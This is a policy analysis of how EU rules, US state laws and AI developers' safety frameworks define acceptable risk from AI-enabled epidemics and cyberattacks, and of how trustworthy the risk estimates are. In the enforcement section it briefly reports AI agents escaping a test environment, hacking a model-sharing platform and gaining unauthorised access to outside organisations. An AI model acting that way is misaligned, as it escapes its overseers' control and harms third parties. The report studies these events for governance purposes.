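Developers can also change the criteria they set in advance, which makes those criteria less binding. A developer that does so must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new framework within five business days. The public gets at most a summary. A company could therefore raise a tier shortly before a release, but the regulator would see the change and the company would have to give reasons. This helps discourage changes made for convenience, but does little about a tier that was too lax from the beginning.

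A numerical limit in the Code would not have solved the problem by itself. Suppose the drafters had allowed each model to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. Righetti's main scenario would exceed this limit and the version with lower willingness would stay within it, although the AI system is the same in both. A developer with a release at stake would presumably prefer the lower estimate. To make such a limit work, regulators would also have to prescribe the baseline, the number of would-be attackers and the method of calculation, or do the calculation themselves.

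In 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for biological and related weapons, cyber offence and other systemic risks. Contractors under these lots are to produce risk models, scenarios and matching thresholds. The AI Office could use these to estimate the harm at a developer's chosen tier and ask why the developer considers it acceptable. Developers are not required to adopt the contractors' thresholds, but one that set a much higher tier would have more to justify to the Office.

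### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

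The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in summer 2026, did not delay these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Neither change affects what Article 55 requires of developers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have used the one-year grace period to prepare.

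Two incidents from the summer then put more pressure on the Commission. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent both companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

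Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Code is broader on this point, since Measure 4.2 covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so a signatory that broke a commitment that goes beyond the Act might face no penalty.

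None of the subjects the Commission named concerns how much risk a developer accepts. Security and monitoring requirements are easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether a safeguard exists and works. To penalise a company for a lax risk tier, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. Neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to compare the tier with, so the Commission would need its own estimate of the harm, and the company would dispute the inputs.

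### Rules outside the EU

Governments and legislators elsewhere have also had to describe unacceptable risk. Two American states quantify the harm, but none of the rules below requires a numerical probability.

| Rules | Legal force | Size of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | None given | Optional |
| NIST's draft guidance, January 2025 | Voluntary | None given | Considered, with no figure required |
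| EU Code, July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | None given | Estimated, but words are enough |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Binding | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Binding | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | "Unreasonable" |

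At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The main ideas of Measures 4.1 and 4.2 were therefore in place a year before the Code, though no regulator would read the companies' justifications.

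In its draft guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to consider how likely each kind of misuse is and how much damage it could do, and to manage the risk before releasing a model. It does not specify a level of risk at which they should stop.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but lets companies set the thresholds. The bill passed by New York's legislature went further, barring the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

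The thresholds in the state laws are low compared with the harms in the research models. Righetti counts only epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, 200 times California's threshold, and a worm as costly as NotPetya would cause about ten times the $1 billion threshold in damage. But the definition excludes some of the largest expected losses because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. A 20% rise in cybercrime, costing about $100 billion a year on GovAI's central estimate, would not count as a catastrophe in California if it came from millions of separate frauds.

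The laws also give no guidance on rare events. American aviation regulators state both a kind of failure and a maximum frequency. California does the equivalent of the first but sets no maximum frequency. Suppose it added a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for each model. A model that added 0.9 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic would be at nine times the limit, and even with the lower estimate of willingness it would be at more than 1.5 times the limit. If the limit were 1 in 200, the model would pass only with the lower estimate. Without a numerical limit, companies and courts have to decide for themselves whether either risk is "material".

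## How AI developers responded

Neither the EU nor the American states set a numerical limit on risk, so each developer must choose its own. Most of the largest Western developers signed the Code. Since it appeared, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced their safety frameworks, and OpenAI has added a second one. Some of these frameworks specify how large a harm they are meant to prevent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish a maximum acceptable probability of that harm. They still base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

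### Who signed the safety chapter

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others probably don't train models large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

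The companies that signed the Code gave different reasons. Anthropic praised its principles of transparency, safety and accountability, and called its standards flexible. Google agreed to sign but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A day later, xAI said that the Act and the Code partly promote safety, but that their other requirements are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules go too far.

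Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Some of the Code's commitments do go further than the Act. But the Code lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk, so Meta did not avoid an externally imposed limit by refusing to sign. Meta must also still comply with Article 55, without the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

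### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

Under OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, before the Code, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach.

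In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least 200 times lower than the one in OpenAI's voluntary policy. A worm as costly as NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in losses, would exceed the new threshold but fall well short of the voluntary one.

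Both definitions give the size of a harm but not how often it may happen. In Righetti's GovAI model, AI adds about 12,000 deaths, or $100 billion, a year on average, and he concludes that this meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But an average yearly loss is a probability multiplied by a size, so it is not the same measure as the size of harm in OpenAI's definition.

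The severity of an event and the expected annual harm that AI adds are different measures, and either can be high while the other is low. If AI adds one percentage point to the yearly probability of a $300 billion disaster, expected annual harm rises by $3 billion, and if it adds 30 points, by $90 billion. Millions of extra frauds could add $100 billion a year without any single event that most people would call a disaster. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people and so is severe by OpenAI's definition, including the ones that would happen without AI.

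The comparison is partly excusable because the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify that the harm must come from one event, but it doesn't mention years or averages either. OpenAI would have to add a frequency to its definition before the two could be compared directly. For example, if it accepted at most a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills 5,000 people, the limit would be five expected deaths a year, and Righetti's scenario would be more than 2,000 times that limit. He may therefore be right that the risk is too high, but this doesn't follow from OpenAI's definition alone.

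OpenAI goes further in its newer framework, where it says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It does not publish these estimates or say what probability of harm would be too high. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but does not define those levels.

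It does publish capability tiers. A model reaches the middle biological tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the middle cyber tier if it removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. These descriptions resemble the conditions in GovAI's models, but they lack numbers such as a ten-point gain or a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, so it would be harder for outsiders to check whether a model meets them.

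OpenAI makes cautious assumptions when it is uncertain what a model can do. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the same model may later do more with better tools. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. These assumptions provide a safety margin, although its size is unknown.

OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for this and three other risks. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. The public document only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, so the full version may contain the missing tiers.

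### Anthropic's move away from a figure

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. It counted only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. OpenAI later used similar wording.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, does not define "catastrophic risk" by a numerical size of harm. It uses the term in its plain meaning, with examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with legal definitions such as California's in separate documents. Its compliance framework for California has a tiered system for cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss-of-control risks. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers adopt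 a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which includes a numerical size of harm.

Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The Frontier Model Forum has conceded that developers have no agreed meaning for "significantly". A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team developing new weapons could use it in place of the few hundred or so leading specialists whose help the team would otherwise need. Anthropic indicates the scale of harm only for this higher threshold, where the weapons must be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

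The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. For its chemical and biological thresholds, it still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests and security against model theft. But the standard of a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely is now a recommendation to all developers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep on its own.

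The argument about competitors has some merit, but it again raises the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues described in 2024. If each of five companies has an equally dangerous model, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the total risk. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small, and by requiring its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

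Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. The policy itself calls only for an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, an overall assessment, and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk, all of which a report could provide without numbers.

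Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable, and other industries do it too. But it needs numbers more than a fixed limit does, because without them a reader can't tell whether large benefits outweigh a small risk or a substantial one.

### Google DeepMind's expected harm without a figure

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses language closer to a risk model's than any other current framework does. An AI model reaches the biological threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold has almost the same wording. Google does not say how much harm counts as severe.

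The phrase is also ambiguous. If it means that the average added harm per year must be severe, Righetti's main scenario would probably qualify and a smaller rise in risk would not. If it means any increase in expected harm from severe events, even a tiny increase in the chance of an epidemic would qualify. Google presumably intends a threshold between these, but would have to give a number to specify it.

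Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added a lower level for biological and related weapons, at which the harm could be "significant but not severe". This level lets Google act earlier. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI staff member objects that the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't distinguish in practice. The staff member also asks for better reasons for the thresholds and more detail on how Google will assess a model's overall risk.

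Google's rules for accepting a risk are more detailed than its thresholds. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached no threshold. Otherwise, Google looks at how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted the relevant misuse, and what other public models can do. These correspond to several factors in a risk model, and Google says expert estimates of "other parameters" will also inform the assessment. Google may therefore already have a rough risk model, but the framework contains no figures from one.

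The automatic approval below the thresholds would also cover a model that made ordinary fraud more profitable without giving anyone the means for a severe attack, however large the total losses were. Google's other policies might address this problem.

Google also uses different baselines at different stages. It defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but when deciding if a model's risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and less well protected. A model might therefore cross a threshold and still be accepted because it adds little risk beyond that of models already available.

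Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI defines its biological tier relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons relative to the best AI models of 2023. Two companies with identical test results could therefore report different amounts of uplift, and a regulator would have to convert the results to a common baseline before comparing them.

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models at the biological and cyber thresholds. Google now starts from level 2 on RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It rejects stricter security for models at the cyber threshold because it says defenders can adapt after a theft and the burden on innovation is "likely not warranted". The cyber risk models were built to inform this kind of trade-off. Google may be right, but it gives no estimate of the harm from a theft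 or the cost of preventing one.

### Meta and xAI

Meta has made changes similar to those of the signatories. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. For each, Meta identifies specific catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then works back to what an AI model would have to contribute, as GovAI does in its worm model. Meta also added the section on loss of control and introduced public safety reports with this version.

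In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), the first of these reports, Meta concludes that its safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the Meta AI app. The Code also uses acceptability as a standard, so refusing to sign it has not led Meta to a very different kind of decision.

xAI has advertised numbers most prominently. In the framework it published at the end of 2025, xAI (2025) adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk as part of its scope and promised "quantitative thresholds". Its framework of August 2025 shows what such thresholds can look like. For malicious use, the rule for releasing a system was that it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. For loss of control, it should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

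Both are numerical risk acceptance criteria, but neither measures harm. The rate of answers to restricted queries measures how well a safeguard works, but not how useful the answers are, how many people ask or what they could do with the help. It may not even show how many attackers the safeguard stops. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success.

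Refusal rates alone would also not satisfy the Code for biological or cyber misuse, because the Code requires tiers that describe what a model can do. A model with little relevant knowledge could have the same refusal rate as one with expert knowledge. In the latest version of its framework, in effect since 30 June, xAI (2026) stresses how difficult it is to anticipate and model everything the public might do with its systems. That difficulty is a reason to give ranges instead of single figures, but it doesn't make a refusal rate a substitute for an estimate of harm.

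The table compares how the five companies describe the harm they want to avoid and how much risk they accept.

| Company and document | Size of harm | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No probability in the definition |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | "Acceptable levels" |
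| Anthropic, voluntary policy | At least as bad as COVID-19, for new weapons only | Benefits must justify the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" | "Acceptable level" |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in three areas | "Acceptable levels" |
| xAI, 2025 versions | California's definition, among other risks | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered |

### From a trial to a decision

Developers that set a threshold must still decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic faced this question with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards if a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

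Part of the evidence was a small trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the threshold for significant additional risk.

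The trial could not have shown a fivefold gain, because the group without AI averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have scored only four times that. With eight to ten people in each group, the average without AI could easily have been different. If it had been 12%, the AI group's 63% would have exceeded the fivefold threshold. Since a ratio depends so much on the baseline, Anthropic would have done better to state the threshold in percentage points, or to choose it after measuring the control group in a pilot.

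A fivefold threshold could also allow the yearly probability of an epidemic in Righetti's model to roughly double, from 0.16% to 0.33%, if novices became five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed. The 2.5-fold gain would add about 0.06 percentage points, or some 1,600 expected deaths a year at the average severity in his model. The true effect is probably smaller, because a better plan doesn't make laboratory work proportionally easier, and safeguards would stop some attackers. But a company that based its threshold on how many expected deaths to accept might well have set it lower.

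Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for needing them. It had decided beforehand to do this for its next most advanced model, partly to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and partly to gain experience in improving them. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, and it resembles OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't be ruled out. The approach works best while safeguards are a fairly small burden, and a company would find it much harder to delay a release for a year on the same grounds.

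Under Anthropic's current policy, the published risk models could help more with decisions about the lower biological threshold than the higher one. The lone attackers in Righetti's model include the kind of people the lower threshold describes. The higher threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. Such teams would often be too large for his model, so it is little help in estimating how much the risk would rise if an AI model crossed that threshold.

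A threshold also shows only whether a model has crossed it. Two models on the same side can differ greatly in how much harm they would add, and a developer would need to know this to decide whether last year's safeguards are still enough.

### Outside assessments

Companies that signed the Code did not consistently earn good grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth place to fourth. The three companies with failing grades were DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which came last. Both xAI and Mistral had signed the safety chapter.

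OpenAI led the risk assessment category because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. These are good reasons for a high grade, but they concern the quality of evidence about capabilities, and a company can do well on them without stating how much harm it would accept.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibility. It is out of date for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have all changed their frameworks since. Frequent revision has advantages in a fast-moving field, but it weakens limits that companies are supposed to set in advance.

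METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and finds that eight set conditions for halting development plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such conditions. Three of these four companies signed the Code's safety chapter, which adds a commitment their own policies lacked by forbidding them to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

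*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter standard, with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Those industries have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, so the comparison is demanding, but it helps show what is missing. For example, aviation regulators set a maximum frequency for catastrophic failures, while no company in the table has an equivalent limit for an epidemic or a computer worm.

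## How far the estimates agree and can be checked

To set a maximum acceptable frequency for AI-enabled epidemics or computer worms, a company or regulator would have to decide how far to trust the published estimates. Agreement between the estimates is a reason to trust them if they measure the same thing and draw on separate evidence. Comparing them with real events would be a stronger check, but it works much better for common cyberattacks than for epidemics.

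### The main results side by side

| Estimate | Event | Harm counted | AI capability | Safeguards | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | Deaths | Ten more percentage points of science graduates can make a virus, and AI helps plan attacks | None | 0.15% a year | 1.05% a year |
| Williams and colleagues | Any human-caused epidemic in 2028, over 100,000 deaths | Deaths, as a threshold only | Matches the top team on the virology test | Not specified | 0.3% | 1.5% |
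| Parry and colleagues | Any human-caused outbreak in 2028, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | Deaths or dollars, as a threshold only | Raises novices' success in a repeat trial from 5% to 25% | Not specified | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Murray and colleagues | Ransomware at small firms by ten-person groups | Dollars | Best systems of late 2025 | None | $104 million a year | $258 million a year |
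| Halstead and Righetti | First major data-damaging worm | Dollars | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits | None, open weights | About 4% a year | $1 billion to $10 billion of added damage a year |

The ransomware figures and the worm baseline are hand calculations from the modellers' inputs.

In the first four rows, AI multiplies the estimated risk by two to seven. This similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because each group chose its own capability condition, and each model would have given a smaller factor for a weaker AI system. Assumptions about safeguards also differ. Righetti and the cyber modellers assume that attackers can use AI freely, while the survey respondents may have allowed for the safeguards they expected in 2028.

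The added harm ranges from about $0.15 billion a year for the ransomware scenario to about $100 billion for the epidemics in Righetti's estimate. The ransomware scenario covers only about a dozen criminal groups, so this gap doesn't show that biological misuse is hundreds of times worse than cyber misuse.

### Two baselines for different events

Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and the surveys' 0.3% cover different events, so their similarity is weaker support for either estimate than it seems. Righetti counts only epidemics that lone attackers start, whereas the surveys also cover laboratory accidents, states and terrorist organisations.

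The different death tolls matter little. Righetti's 90% range for deaths per epidemic starts at 100,000, so about 95% of the epidemics in his model would also pass the survey's threshold. Applying that threshold would lower his baseline only to about 0.14%.

The difference in the causes covered matters much more. If Righetti is right, lone attackers account for nearly half of the survey's 0.3% median. But an expert who thought that accidents alone had a 0.28% chance of causing such an epidemic could also answer 0.3%. That would leave at most 0.02% for lone attackers, a seventh of Righetti's figure. The median therefore sets an upper limit on his baseline but almost no lower limit. Even the upper limit is not firm, because a quarter of the panel in the later survey answered 1% or more.

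AI increases the risk by 0.9 percentage points in Righetti's model and by 1.2 in the survey by Williams and colleagues. These figures are consistent if lone attackers account for three quarters of the risk that AI adds, but Williams and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether they believed that. The two cyber models can't be used to confirm each other, because one is about a worm and none of SaferAI's nine scenarios is.

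### Shared authors and shared evidence

Most of the biological estimates come from a small group of people. Righetti wrote the model of lone attackers and is second of thirteen authors on the survey by Williams and colleagues. He also co-wrote the worm report and is a senior author of the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both biological surveys and helped run the survey on worms. It also recommended five respondents from its first survey as reviewers of Righetti's model.

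The evidence also overlaps. Righetti used answers from the first survey to estimate how long attackers persist and how often they succeed, inside and outside the laboratory. He also consulted its answers on deaths per epidemic, but he describes these as a validation of his estimate, not as independent evidence.

Even the review by six experts was not fully independent, because two of them, Gary Ackerman and Rocco Casagrande, had already helped with the report through discussions or interviews, according to Righetti's acknowledgements. Casagrande also owns Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose 2016 study was one of Righetti's sources for the chance that a released virus spreads.

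None of this is improper, and few people know enough about both AI and biosecurity to do the work. But it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are right. Nobody has measured how correlated their errors are, but if the correlation were 0.8, averaging two estimates would be about as good as having 1.1 independent ones.

SaferAI's cyber work is more independent, with a different lead team and its own panel of experts, but there is no comparable estimate to check it against. For biology, a second team could provide a comparison by estimating exactly the event that Righetti defined, without first seeing his numbers or the survey's.

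### Attackers who choose and adapt

Agreement among the estimates would also be weak evidence if the method were wrong, and there is an old dispute about whether probability models suit terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. DHS published a bioterrorism assessment using this method in 2006.

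*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by the US National Research Council, found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the department's results. It also found that the models were far more detailed than the data could support, and it questioned how the department had represented terrorists' behaviour. The department replied that some of the recommendations went well beyond a review of methods and were hard for its science directorate to act on.

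Righetti's model has six parameters, so the complaint about excessive detail hardly applies to it, but the question about behaviour is a serious one for it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm if it does. Current models of AI misuse have almost the same structure. Brown and Cox argue that such a formula suits earthquakes and equipment failures but not attacks, because attackers gather information before they act and may act on information that the modeller lacks.

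In one example, an attacker can use plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A success kills a million people unless the defender has prepared. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Under a conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and puts all the defences there, which saves 540,000 lives on average.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if it wouldn't, the attacker switches to plan A. Concentrating on plan B still saves 540,000 lives, but preparing for both plans saves 576,000, so the conventional advice is now the worse choice.

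The attacker's overall chance of success has also risen, from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), although neither plan has become easier. AI could have the same effect by helping people recognise a plan that will fail. A model that estimates only how much AI helps with each step of a fixed plan would miss this gain.

Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the method by arguing that every probability, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards, depends on what the estimator knows. On this view, intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot do this when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. They recommend choosing defences that limit the worst expected loss across all the attack probabilities the evidence allows.

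Righetti discusses this literature and intends his own model's estimates only to inform decisions, not to settle them. He combines the estimates with qualitative evidence and lets reviewers override the calculated result. These safeguards limit the harm a wrong estimate can do, but they don't correct the estimate itself.

A stronger defence is that the AI risk models serve a different purpose. Brown and Cox are mainly concerned with a defender choosing which targets to protect. An AI developer wants to know whether a capability raises total harm, which depends less on which target an attacker picks. But attackers' adaptation matters again once the developer adds safeguards. If refusals stop 80% of would-be attackers from using a model, and half of those switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the safeguards prevent only 40% of would-be attackers from getting help.

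In Righetti's model, the objection mainly affects willingness and operational success, because people decide whether to try and the police respond to them. It hardly affects the number of science graduates or the difficulty of laboratory work, since a virus doesn't respond strategically to an attacker. Righetti accepts that willingness depends on the expected effort and chance of success. He writes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. His AI scenario represents this with a single doubling of willingness among people without a biology doctorate, and he suggests modelling the link formally in future work.

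SaferAI's models are more exposed to errors from adaptation, because each one fixes the attacker, the target and the method, and assumes that defenders don't react. Criminals can move between types of attack. If 50 of them switched from data theft to ransomware, the ransomware model would count them as new attackers, but the data-theft model might not subtract them. The worm model avoids part of the problem by stopping at the first major attack. Survey respondents can allow for adaptation when they estimate a total, but a probability alone doesn't show whether they did.

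### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a second objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a record of good judgement. They think that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these justifications.

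Their argument about track records applies to the biological surveys. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of a thousand or more. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A superforecaster could therefore earn an excellent record on elections and wars while overestimating the yearly risk of an epidemic several times over.

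Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to err on the high side. People who worry about a catastrophe are more likely to study it, and the same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has some reason to choose a higher number. Both reasons for bias are plausible, but they don't show how large it is, and biosecurity experts could also underestimate a kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

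Brown and Cox also argue, citing work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that expert forecasts of what political leaders and combatants will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Tetlock's later research identified the superforecasters, and he co-authored the survey by Williams and colleagues. That survey's inclusion of superforecasters answers part of Brown and Cox's criticism, but not the part about rare events.

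Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of comparable events is a matter of degree, and an epidemic started by a terrorist has closer precedents than extinction does. Historians have recorded natural epidemics for centuries, governments count graduates, and trials can measure what novices achieve in a laboratory. The objection therefore applies only weakly to those inputs to Righetti's model. It applies much more strongly to his estimates of willingness and of the chance that a known virus could start an epidemic. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell a once-in-100-years event from a once-in-1,000-years event without long observation. The objection applies even more strongly to the survey totals, because no visible calculation supports any part of them.

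Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and accept that companies may find them helpful. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those who disagree, while a private company doesn't. The EU's Code of Practice blurs this distinction, because the company makes the estimate but must then justify its decision to a regulator.

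In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. A probability of 25% could come from an expert who is 25% certain that a catastrophe will occur and 75% certain that it won't, or from one whose figures are 0.1% and 0.3% and who is ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is the same, but the second expert has hardly any evidence. Experts asked these questions about willingness would probably report mostly ignorance, which a median conceals. Lohn contrasts such cases with ordinary cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics.

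### What cyber incidents and losses can test

Murray and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI was already giving real attackers meaningful help. In August that year, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November it attributed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI did 80–90% of the work in that campaign, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

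These cases provide evidence about particular model inputs. The first suggests that AI lets one person attack more targets, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts expected attempts per attacker to matter least. The second is weak evidence against their view that AI might hinder skilled spies, because a state-sponsored group chose to use AI for most of an operation. But nobody knows how many organisations the same people would have breached without AI. A developer also sees only the misuse it detects on its own systems, so more reports could mean more attacks or better monitoring.

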